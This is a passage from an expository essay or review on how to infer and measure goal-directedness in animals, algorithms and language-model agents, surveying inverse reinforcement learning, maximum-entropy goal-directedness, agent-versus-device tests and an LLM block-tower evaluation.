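If it reaches a second junction like the first and again takes the shorter way to A, the probability of A rises to 98%. The probability also depends on what we knew beforehand. If we know that the experimenter puts the cheese at B four times out of five, the first left turn raises the probability of A from 20% to only 65%.

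An action is evidence for a goal only if it is more likely under that goal than under the alternatives, so the surroundings affect how much we can infer from a turn. If a fallen block closes the right-hand passage, the mouse has to turn left wherever the cheese is. A left turn is then certain under either goal, and the probability of A stays at 50%.

Baker and his colleagues had adults watch a figure move through simple mazes and judge where it was heading. The adults' judgements closely matched the model's, which is good evidence that people reason in roughly the way the model describes. The match does not show that the adults' conclusions are correct, since they and the model may make the same assumptions.

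The most important assumption concerns β, which determines how reliably the mouse takes the better route. Here is what we should conclude from one left turn, starting from even odds:

| Assumed β | Probability that the cheese is at A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 62% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 12% |

When β is 0, the mouse turns at random, so we learn nothing from its turn about where the cheese is. When β is negative, the mouse tends to do whatever serves its goal *worst*, so if it turns left, the cheese is probably on the right.

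### The player who always loses

Engineers face the same problem when they want a machine to learn a task by watching an expert. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine looks for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies. If nothing has any value to the mouse, turning left, turning right and sitting still are equally good. Every policy is optimal, so no behaviour could be evidence against this reward function.

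Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer reward functions that make the expert's choices better than the alternatives by a wide margin. The calculation about the mouse rules out indifference in a different way, because an indifferent mouse would turn left only half the time, so a long run of well-chosen turns would be very unlikely. But both remedies add an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour, and that assumption may be false.

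Take Olga, who plays chess at her club every week and has lost her last two hundred games. In a typical position she has one move that gives her a 60% chance of winning and another that gives her 20%, and three times out of four she plays the second. Her record fits at least four descriptions:

- She wants to win, but she overlooks bishops and panics when her clock runs low.
- She wants to lose, and is fairly good at it.
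- She wants to win, but tends to choose whatever serves her goal worst.
- She wants nothing from the game, and her moves are just habits.

The second and third descriptions predict the same moves. Olga plays the worse move 75% of the time whether her utility is her chance of winning and β is −2.75, or her utility is *minus* her chance of winning and β is +2.75, because the choice rule depends only on the product of β and utility.

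Premack and Premack saw a related difficulty in the work on infants. If an observer credits agents with goals only when they act rationally, nobody can have a goal and pursue it irrationally. Such an observer would have to say that Olga is trying to lose or that she isn't trying to do anything, when most people would believe the first description.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent by a reward function and a "planner", which turns a reward function into a policy. We observe only the policy. Given any pair that produces it, we can negate the reward function and change the planner so that it treats each reward function as the old planner treated its negative. The new pair produces the same policy.

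Preferring the simplest pair does not lead us to the sensible description, and may lead us away from it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Reversing both parts of a pair adds only a few symbols, and which version is shorter can depend on the programming language. Explaining Olga's moves as "habits" raises an even worse problem. Any correct description of her must generate her moves, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. That program, together with the statement that she wants nothing, is already a complete description. The sensible description has to specify both what she wants and the particular ways she goes wrong, which will probably make it longer.

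Olga pays for lessons and groans when she loses, which convinces us that she wants to win. But these facts are also behaviour, and a reversed description can cover them too, in which she hates improving and groans with delight. We reject that description because we assume that people groan at what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that we cannot derive them from observations alone.

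Evolution is of limited help in inferring an animal's goal from its behaviour. A mouse whose goal was to starve, but which always did what served its goals worst, would eat as well as any other mouse, so natural selection would not favour one over the other.

### Predicting a new situation

We may be able to predict what an agent will do next without knowing its true goal. Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt examine how far this is possible in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume that an agent acts on an internal model of how its world works, and prove bounds on what it may do in environments where nobody has observed it. Past behaviour cannot determine what the agent will do within those bounds.

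Suppose a mouse wants cheese and goes wherever it thinks cheese is more likely. A lamp over the left arm of its maze lights up on half the trials. The left arm has cheese in 90% of the trials when the lamp is lit, and never when it is dark. The right arm has cheese in 60% of trials, whether or not the lamp is lit. After long experience, the mouse goes left when the lamp is lit and right when it is dark.

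Now we switch the lamp on ourselves, in full view of the mouse. If the mouse thinks that the lamp makes cheese appear, it will expect cheese on the left 90% of the time and go there. If it thinks that the lamp only signals cheese that is already there, it will see that our switching the lamp on doesn't affect where the cheese is. It will expect cheese on the left only 45% of the time, the average over all trials, and go right. Until now, both beliefs would have led to the same behaviour.

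The mouse's experience still limits what it can believe. On half the trials the lamp would have lit up anyway, and those trials contribute 45 percentage points to the chance of cheese. The mouse has no evidence of what switching on the lamp would do in the other half, which could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. If its beliefs fit its experience, it must therefore put the chance between 45% and 95%. We could confidently predict that the mouse would go left if the right arm had cheese in only 40% of trials, but we can't when the figure is 60%, which falls within that range. Even ten thousand more ordinary trials would not narrow the range enough to let us predict its choice.

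We would learn far more from a single trial in which we work the switch. Other interventions, such as moving the cheese out of the north-east corner, can also distinguish between goals, because the competing descriptions predict different behaviour in the new situation. But no intervention can distinguish a description from its reverse, because an agent with the opposite goal and the opposite planner would make the same choice in every situation. An intervention can therefore narrow down the goal only if we first assume something about how the agent pursues it.

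We can sometimes judge an agent's ability by relying on a goal we think we already know. Suppose Olga keeps losing at chess, and we offer her £1,000 for each win. If she starts winning, she was probably losing on purpose, and if she goes on losing, she is probably just bad at chess. This test assumes that she wants the money, which is safe to assume about almost anyone, but we know it from our experience of people and not from her games. We know much less about what a neural network can be relied on to want, so it is harder to test one the same way.

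## Measuring how well a goal explains a system

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal that best fits a system's behaviour, even if the system has no goals. Applied to a pendulum, it might return a preference for hanging straight down. So we also need to know whether any goal explains the behaviour, and how well. Several groups of researchers have tried to quantify this, most of them building on Daniel Dennett's work.

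### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's materials. From the *design stance*, we assume that it works as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires.

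A chess program's moves can be predicted in three ways. An engineer could in principle follow the currents through the chips, and a programmer could work through the code. An opponent who can do neither can still predict that the program will take an undefended queen, because it is trying to win.

Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on this claim. This approach doesn't require us to find a goal inside the system, and it allows for degrees, since a goal may help our predictions a lot or only a little. But it needs a standard of comparison, because "it wants to reach the ground" correctly predicts that a dropped stone will fall, yet few people would say that the stone has a goal.

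### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a difficulty for anyone who identifies having a goal with maximising a utility function. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as though it were maximising expected utility. It is tempting to conclude that a capable AI system, which would avoid inconsistent choices, must therefore pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's objection and accepts that it is technically sound:

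1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

The first premise is easy to prove. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could assign 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation.

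This utility function fits the creature perfectly but doesn't explain its behaviour. Suppose the creature twitches left or right 1,000 times without any pattern. A list of its twitches takes 1,000 bits to write down. The utility function has to contain the same list, so it takes at least as many bits, and it doesn't help us predict the next twitch. Now suppose a mouse passes 1,000 junctions on its way to various pieces of cheese. We can work out every turn from a map and the rule that the mouse takes the shortest way to the cheese. The same rule also predicts what the mouse will do in a maze it has never seen.

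The natural reply to Shah is therefore that a goal has to explain the behaviour better than rival explanations that mention no goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can enforce this by penalising complicated utility functions or by considering only goals that concern something other than the system's own actions. Either rule excludes the creature's supposed desire to twitch as it does.

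### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description gives a rule that maps the system's inputs directly to its outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does what is best for achieving it. Every system can be described in both ways, so they ask which kind of description fits a given system better.

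Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the idea. A stone falls along a parabola, and if we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes that path. Newton's laws give us the path directly, so the stone is better described as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

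The formal version uses Bayes' rule. Orseau and colleagues start by treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely, which gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible devices. In the general version, descriptions that take fewer bits get more weight.

The test uses a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and chooses the best move most of the time. A device responds only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion different rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability under the agent and device descriptions, so a lower number means a better fit.

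| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Every point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The trip to the magenta balloon therefore favours "agent" by about 940 to 1. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon favours "agent" even more strongly, because few devices would have completed such a long and difficult trip.

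The method compares two explanations and can favour one of them even when both are bad. For the random path, Bayes' rule gives "device" a probability of 92%, but guessing that all four moves were equally likely at every step would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation.

The results also depend on which goals and devices we allow. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device description scored 64.5. An agent description with a fixed goal scored 92.1, but one that let the agent change its goal occasionally scored 30.3. So the same path counts as the work of a device or of an agent, depending on whether our agents can change their goals. Similarly, the triangle that turns at walls might have looked more like an agent if avoiding walls had been one of the possible goals.

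Allowing every possible device does not remove this dependence. A computer program can contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding the fixed length of the planner to the description. However much behaviour we observe, the agent description can never be ahead by more than that length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But this penalty does not count the planning in agent descriptions, so everything may look like an agent. To correct this, they propose, for example, doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. They aptly call the resulting probability "subjective".

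*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two further criticisms. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, no goal could give a shorter description than "it goes left". The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it may attribute a purpose to something that fits one by luck, such as a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock may not be the best example, since "it stays where it is" is a very short device description. But the criticism applies to the simulated mouse that heads for the north-east corner. As long as the cheese is always in that corner, the mouse's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of reaching cheese.

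### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues define a score that does not depend on shortening a description, so it works even for a single choice. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and calculate it in three steps:

1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These model policies cover every level of skill and assume nothing else about how the agent behaves. In simple cases they follow the exponential choice rule, with a different β for each level.
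3. Find the model policy that best predicts what the system does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

For a system with policy π that chooses between *n* options, the formula is

MEG(π) = max E[log π\*(D | O) − log(1/*n*)]

where D is the system's decision, O is what it observed beforehand, and π\* is a model policy. The average, E, is over the decisions that the system actually makes, and the maximum is over all the model policies. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms for each.

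Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The model policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A more skilled model mouse would predict the real one less well. A model that goes to the cheese 90% of the time would give a score of only 0.15, and a perfect one would assign zero probability to the real mouse's mistakes.

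An optimal mouse always goes to the cheese, and the perfect model predicts this with certainty. The mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that ignores the cheese and turns at random scores 0.

We can read these scores as amounts of evidence. Each run by the optimal mouse doubles the odds that its behaviour has something to do with the cheese. Ten runs by the 80% mouse typically raise the odds to about 7 to 1. Longer tasks provide more evidence and allow higher scores, so we can't directly compare a score from a long maze with one from a single turn.

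Doubling all the utilities does not change MEG, because halving β gives the same model policies. Earlier methods lacked this property, so a mouse could seem more goal-directed merely because someone had written its utilities as 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. This is because the model policies include those with a negative β, which do as badly as possible, and one of these predicts the mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this result is right because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident, and a mouse that can see the cheese and always goes the other way isn't missing it by accident. They add that we could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance, although they don't do so.

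This is the same ambiguity as in Olga's chess record, which fits both a skilled attempt to lose and a perverse attempt to win. MEG gives both descriptions the same score. It can therefore show that the cheese matters to what the mouse does, but not whether the mouse wants it, so it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

Often we don't know which utility function to try, so MEG can use the best score from any utility function over a chosen set of variables. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possibilities: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers missing it or is indifferent. None of these is likely to predict the twitching creature better than chance. But if we include the creature's own twitches among the variables, it gets the maximum score as long as it always twitches the same way in the same situation. So MEG answers Shah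 only if we leave a system's actions out of its possible goals.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. When the goal was one square long, the optimal policy scored 37.8. When they made the goal four squares long, the score for the new optimal policy fell to 18.9, because more policies now do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The best score from any utility function hardly changed, going from 34.3 to 35.4. The agent still headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal consisting of just those squares predicted its path better than the goal it had actually been given. (The 34.3 ought to be at least 37.8, but the search for the best utility function can miss it.)

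A policy that made one move in ten at random scored only 2.4 for the intended goal, probably because random moves beside a cliff sharply reduce the reward. MEG fits a model agent that does about as badly overall, and such an agent would make mistakes everywhere, whereas the tested policy follows a perfect route apart from occasional slips. A low score can therefore result from random errors as well as from the lack of a goal.

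### Changing what actions do

The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. The simulated mouse gets a perfect score for reaching cheese while the cheese stays in the north-east corner, but not once we move the cheese around. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, an idea they credit to Kenton and colleagues.

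Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe does not, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and heads left or right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse heads right because that gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), compared with 30% if it heads left.

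We can change either the cheese or the ice. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should go left. If we leave the cheese usually on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, it should also go left, because that now makes it more likely to end up on the right. A mouse that just runs towards the side where it usually finds cheese would adapt to the change in the cheese but not to the change in the ice.

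The mouse needs a chance to find out about these changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish an intervention on a single run from an intervention on the *mechanism*, which applies to every run and so lets the mouse learn from experience. Their diagrams pair each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, with a variable for the mechanism behind it. If changing the mechanism for the ice or the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, the mouse is an agent.

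This test is demanding enough that a thermostat alone fails it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on and the room will get colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself but is one when considered together with its designers, because they would have built it differently for a different heater. They treat most reinforcement learners the same way. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the policy is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

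On this view our simulated mouse is not an agent. It goes round a wall we put in its way, but the rule that connects what it sees with what it does stays the same. This seems too strict if we want to know what the mouse will do next, because its training is over and "it is heading for the north-east corner" still predicts its detour. The test works better for explaining how the mouse came to have such a useful rule. A fixed policy could also pass if it had learned to notice when its actions had new effects and to act differently.

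MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes something a mechanism. We can draw the same situation with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only if we include them. The algorithm also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Dennett's approach suggests that agency is a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG has its own weakness, since a measurement may not hold in situations unlike those in which it was made. The two methods could be combined by calculating MEG after each of a series of interventions, which they leave for future work.

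### Looking inside the system

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely two random processes are to produce a policy. One process picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that does well on it. A policy's goal-directedness is

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

These probabilities are hard to calculate, so a trained classifier estimates which process a policy came from. If the classifier assigns an 80% probability to the policy having come from a random reward, then G is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In another version, the rewards are *sparse*, meaning that only a few states carry any, so a successful policy has to look further ahead.

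In small artificial worlds with ten states, the classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that came from rewards did this less often and kept more states within reach. In a harder test, Xu and Rivera took policies trained to drive a simulated taxi and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier should have rated these policies as less goal-directed, but it gave them roughly the same ratings as before. Xu and Rivera report this failure and call their taxi tests inconclusive.

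In an experiment with language models, versions of LLaMA-2-7B were fine-tuned on mathematics problems in different ways. Some learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. Classifiers were trained to distinguish the versions by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A classifier trained on one set of problems could usually tell the versions apart on another set.

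This shows that different kinds of training leave detectable traces in a model, but not that the traces are related to goals. Xu and Rivera chose the one-token method by analogy with sparse rewards. A reward that comes only at the end of a maze makes planning worthwhile, but a model that learns from one random token is still learning to predict tokens from less information. The classifier might be detecting only how much information the model received.

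Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this kind of search is misguided because different systems can implement the same goal in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

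The experiment is weak evidence that networks do not encode goals. Reordering a network's units changes its list of weights without changing anything it does, so goals are especially hard to find in raw weights. Xu and Rivera used activations instead. We could also easily tell the two groups apart by giving the networks some examples to sort. Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also cite research in which mice seemed to keep track of their progress through a task rather than a particular goal. Someone looking for a representation of cheese in either animal might find none.

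### Hard cases

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG and related measures on variations of the mouse-and-cheese example to show that the measures fail.

Suppose a mouse wanders about a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so every policy is optimal and the mouse seems to be pursuing cheese perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score in this case is 0. When all policies achieve the same utility, the only model policy is random guessing, which can't predict behaviour better than the random-guessing baseline. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote but object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is *equally* directed at the cheese. This is true, but it isn't a problem for the measure, because behaviour can be equally directed at the cheese when none of it is directed at the cheese at all.

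The case raises a different problem from the one they describe. A hungry mouse may search an empty grid for cheese, just as a dog digs for a bone that is no longer there. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, the same as a mouse that doesn't care for cheese. To tell the two apart, we would have to observe them in grids that contain cheese. MacDermott and colleagues rightly say that a lack of evidence for a goal "does not necessarily mean" that there is none, and the score of 0 should be read that way.

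If a stone replaces the mouse, it too does as well as it possibly can, because it can't move. By the same proof, its score is 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge.

**The black hole.** A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the proof may not apply here, because the mouse's choices lead to different states. Strictly, the theorem covers only outcomes that the system cannot influence at all, but the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. This is true if all that matters is ending up in the hole, so the score is again 0. The mouse may get a positive score for a different goal, falling in as late as possible, because its choices may affect when it falls in.

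Suppose two mice look for the same piece of cheese, and each takes account of what the other does. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a diagram of this situation contains a loop, since each decision depends on the other, and that MEG doesn't allow loops. But they describe the mice as observing each other's decisions while also deciding simultaneously, which is hard to imagine. If each mouse instead reacts to the other's previous move, the loop disappears, and we can calculate a score for one mouse by treating the other as part of its surroundings, like the ice.

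This works as a summary of what the mouse has done, but it may predict badly if the second mouse changes its habits in response to the first. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and which it is depends on what it expects its rival to do. Kenton and colleagues allow for several agents and for loops among their mechanism variables, so their framework can at least represent the situation, but the calculation grows quickly. If each mouse makes ten left-or-right moves, there are already more than a million combinations, and each further step quadruples the number. None of the measures overcomes this problem, but it is a computational one, and Rajcic and Søgaard agree that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

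**Finer-grained goals.** Rajcic and Søgaard have found a real gap in MEG. It cannot determine whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, because it systematically favours the more detailed goal. Any preference about cheese in general is also a preference about particular kinds of cheese, one that treats them all alike. The best utility function over kinds of cheese therefore scores at least as high as the best one over cheese in general. MacDermott and colleagues prove a similar result about means and ends. If the mouse can affect its hunger only by reaching the cheese, reaching the cheese must score at least as high as satisfying its hunger. In the cliff experiment, too, a narrower goal scored higher than the intended one.

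Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions but leave others, as with the woodpecker and its grubs. There may also be no fact about which of the remaining descriptions is correct. A person who goes out to buy cheese may never have considered whether she would accept mozzarella, and then no measure should count mozzarella as included in her goal or excluded from it.

### Relative to what?

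Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". They think a score measures only how well a system fits the model we use to study it, and that if we look for intentional behaviour, we are bound to find some.

The last of these claims is wrong about the measures they discuss. Orseau and colleagues tested whether the triangle that ran in circles was an agent and found that it was far better described as a device. A mouse that turns at random gets a MEG of 0, even if an observer would like to explain its movements by a desire for the cheese.

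Every score depends on choices made by the person measuring, just as a train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train. Once we have said which, everyone should get the same speed. The mouse's score is objective in the same ordinary sense, because once we have specified its options, what it sees and the outcome we are asking about, anyone who does the calculation will get 0.19. The agent-or-device probability depends more heavily on the observer, because two people with different assumptions about which devices are likely can watch the same triangle and reach different answers without either making a mistake.

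We have no rule for choosing the outcome. Physicists can convert a speed measured from the platform into one measured from another train, but nobody has a formula for converting a mouse's score for getting cheese into its score for relieving hunger, or for deciding which outcome describes the mouse better. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no existing measure shows how goal-directed a system is without further qualification. But their cases don't show that such a measure is impossible, because they cover only a few proposals and existing results already deal with several of the problems they raise.

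They recommend running realistic simulations with many agents and observing features such as persistence, without first assuming that the agents have goals. This could reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. But to call an agent persistent, we have to say what it persists in doing, and we can describe that as finely or as coarsely as the mouse's interest in cheese.

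## Attributing goals to language-model agents

Nadia asks an AI travel agent to buy her a train ticket to Leeds for less than £40. It finds a fare of £55, tries two more websites and buys a ticket for £38. We would naturally say that it tried the other websites in order to find a cheaper fare. But "it" could refer to several things, and they need not all have the same goal.

### Whose goal?

The travel agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The model itself has no memory between calls. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe a "language agent" as a language model surrounded by other software: a store of notes, a loop that keeps calling the model, ways to observe and act, and often a list of goals. Suppose the company that runs Nadia's agent has also told the model to play Max, a cheerful man who loves a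 bargain. The goal could then belong to the model as its engineers trained it, to the model as it follows Nadia's instruction, to Max, or to the whole system.

One reason to attribute goals to any of these is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well. *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (Goldstein and Lederman 2025) takes this approach. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) discusses a rival view, "bibliotechnism", that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses and only transmit what people have written. The paper partly defends this view, since even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from older ones written by people. The messages Nadia receives may get their meaning this way, but that doesn't explain why the agent passed over the £55 fare.

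Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text. According to *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, the model's goal is therefore, broadly, to model text, although in a particular case it depends on the task. Training explains how the model got its abilities, but a learner's goal can differ from what its training rewarded, as the mouse that heads for the north-east corner showed. A model that wanted to predict text well would also have a reason to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, such as one word repeated endlessly. And a goal of predicting text fits buying the £55 ticket as well as buying the £38 one, so it can't explain the choice between them.

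Nadia's instruction explains the choice much better. If she had asked for the earliest train, the agent would probably have ignored the price. A goal can direct what a system does even if it comes from somebody else, as this one comes from Nadia. But models don't always do what their instructions require. They may refuse, stop early or stray from the task. So the instruction gives us a hypothesis about the system's goal, which we have to test.

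When a language-model agent plays Max, a character who loves a bargain, that trait might explain why the agent keeps searching after it finds a fare of £39. The model itself may not want a bargain, since it could play a spendthrift just as easily, and a novelist can write a murderer's lines without wanting to kill anyone. Unlike the murderer's lines, however, what the model writes as Max operates a web browser and a bank card. If the model keeps buying what Max would buy, we can predict the purchases from Max's goals, whether or not the model has any of its own.

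The best reason to attribute the goal to the whole system is that the goal persists through interruptions. If the connection fails halfway through the search, the loop calls the model again, the model reads in the notes that the best fare so far is £41, and the search continues. The model could not have remembered the fare without the notes. However, someone could change the system's goal by editing one line of the notes, so the goal looks more like a thermostat's setting than a person's ambition. AI companies also differ in whether they emphasise the system or the model. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while in Anthropic's definition the language model directs its own processes and use of tools.

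We can use different levels for different purposes. To predict which ticket the agent will buy, we should look at Nadia's instruction. To predict whether it will still be looking tomorrow, we should look at the loop and the notes. But it is a mistake to treat evidence about one level as evidence about another. For example, if a model writes "I must not let them switch me off" in a story, that is some evidence about the character but very little about what the system would do with access to the switch.

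### When the ambulance is already coming

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to find out which outcomes a system intends. They put the system in a situation, see what it does, then bring about one of the outcomes by other means and see whether its behaviour changes. In one example, a user tells GPT-4 that he thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to seek emergency help immediately. When the prompt adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 gives different advice. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended the ambulance to come.

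This is the test we applied to the woodpecker when we offered it a dish of grubs, and again we can't use it to identify which of several possible goals explains the behaviour. GPT-4's advice would change whether its goal was to keep the man alive, to give him an appropriate answer, or just to continue the text as a sensible doctor would, because none of these goals is served by telling him to call an ambulance he has already called. The test does rule out some explanations, such as a fixed habit of replying to the words "heart attack" with the same warning.

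### Using the abilities a model has

A travel agent that buys a £55 ticket when a cheaper one is available may be bad at finding fares, or it may be good at finding them but have stopped looking. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a test to distinguish these two cases. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

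The models work in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. They can measure a block as often as they like, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of sixteen by about 0.2 cm. There are four main tasks:

- *Information gathering.* The model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, without knowing their heights.
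- *Cognitive effort.* The model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. Five blocks allow only 15 divisions.
- *Plan and execute.* The model also has to build the two towers, move by move. One move in five may turn into a random one, and one time in five an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears.
- *Combined.* The model has to do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

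Everitt and colleagues also test each ability separately. For instance, they ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate how well a model with those errors would do at the tower task if it measured every block as carefully as it had measured the single one. The score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

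A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its separate abilities allow, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than choosing at random. Here are two imaginary models building the tallest tower from two of five blocks:

| | Random tower | Predicted tower | Actual tower | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at measuring | 15 cm | 17 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.75 |
| Poor at measuring | 15 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 |

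The first model builds the taller tower and gets the lower score, because it could have done better.

A performance measure would rank these models in the opposite order. Lassiter and Bent define goal-directed behaviour as the *ability* to form, understand and achieve objectives, which would also favour the first model. Maximum entropy goal-directedness has a similar bias, since a mouse with a poor sense of smell scores lower than one with a good sense, however keen both are on cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for ability might also deal with their example of a stone that craves cheese, but the stone gets no score because its predicted and random results are the same, which makes the formula divide by zero.

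In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the margin of error leaves this uncertain. The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but continued without taking more.

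The results for the plan-and-execute task show most clearly how the score differs from performance. No model did this task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built towers as well in the larger task as they did when tower building was tested separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the other models on the larger task, so they scored lower.

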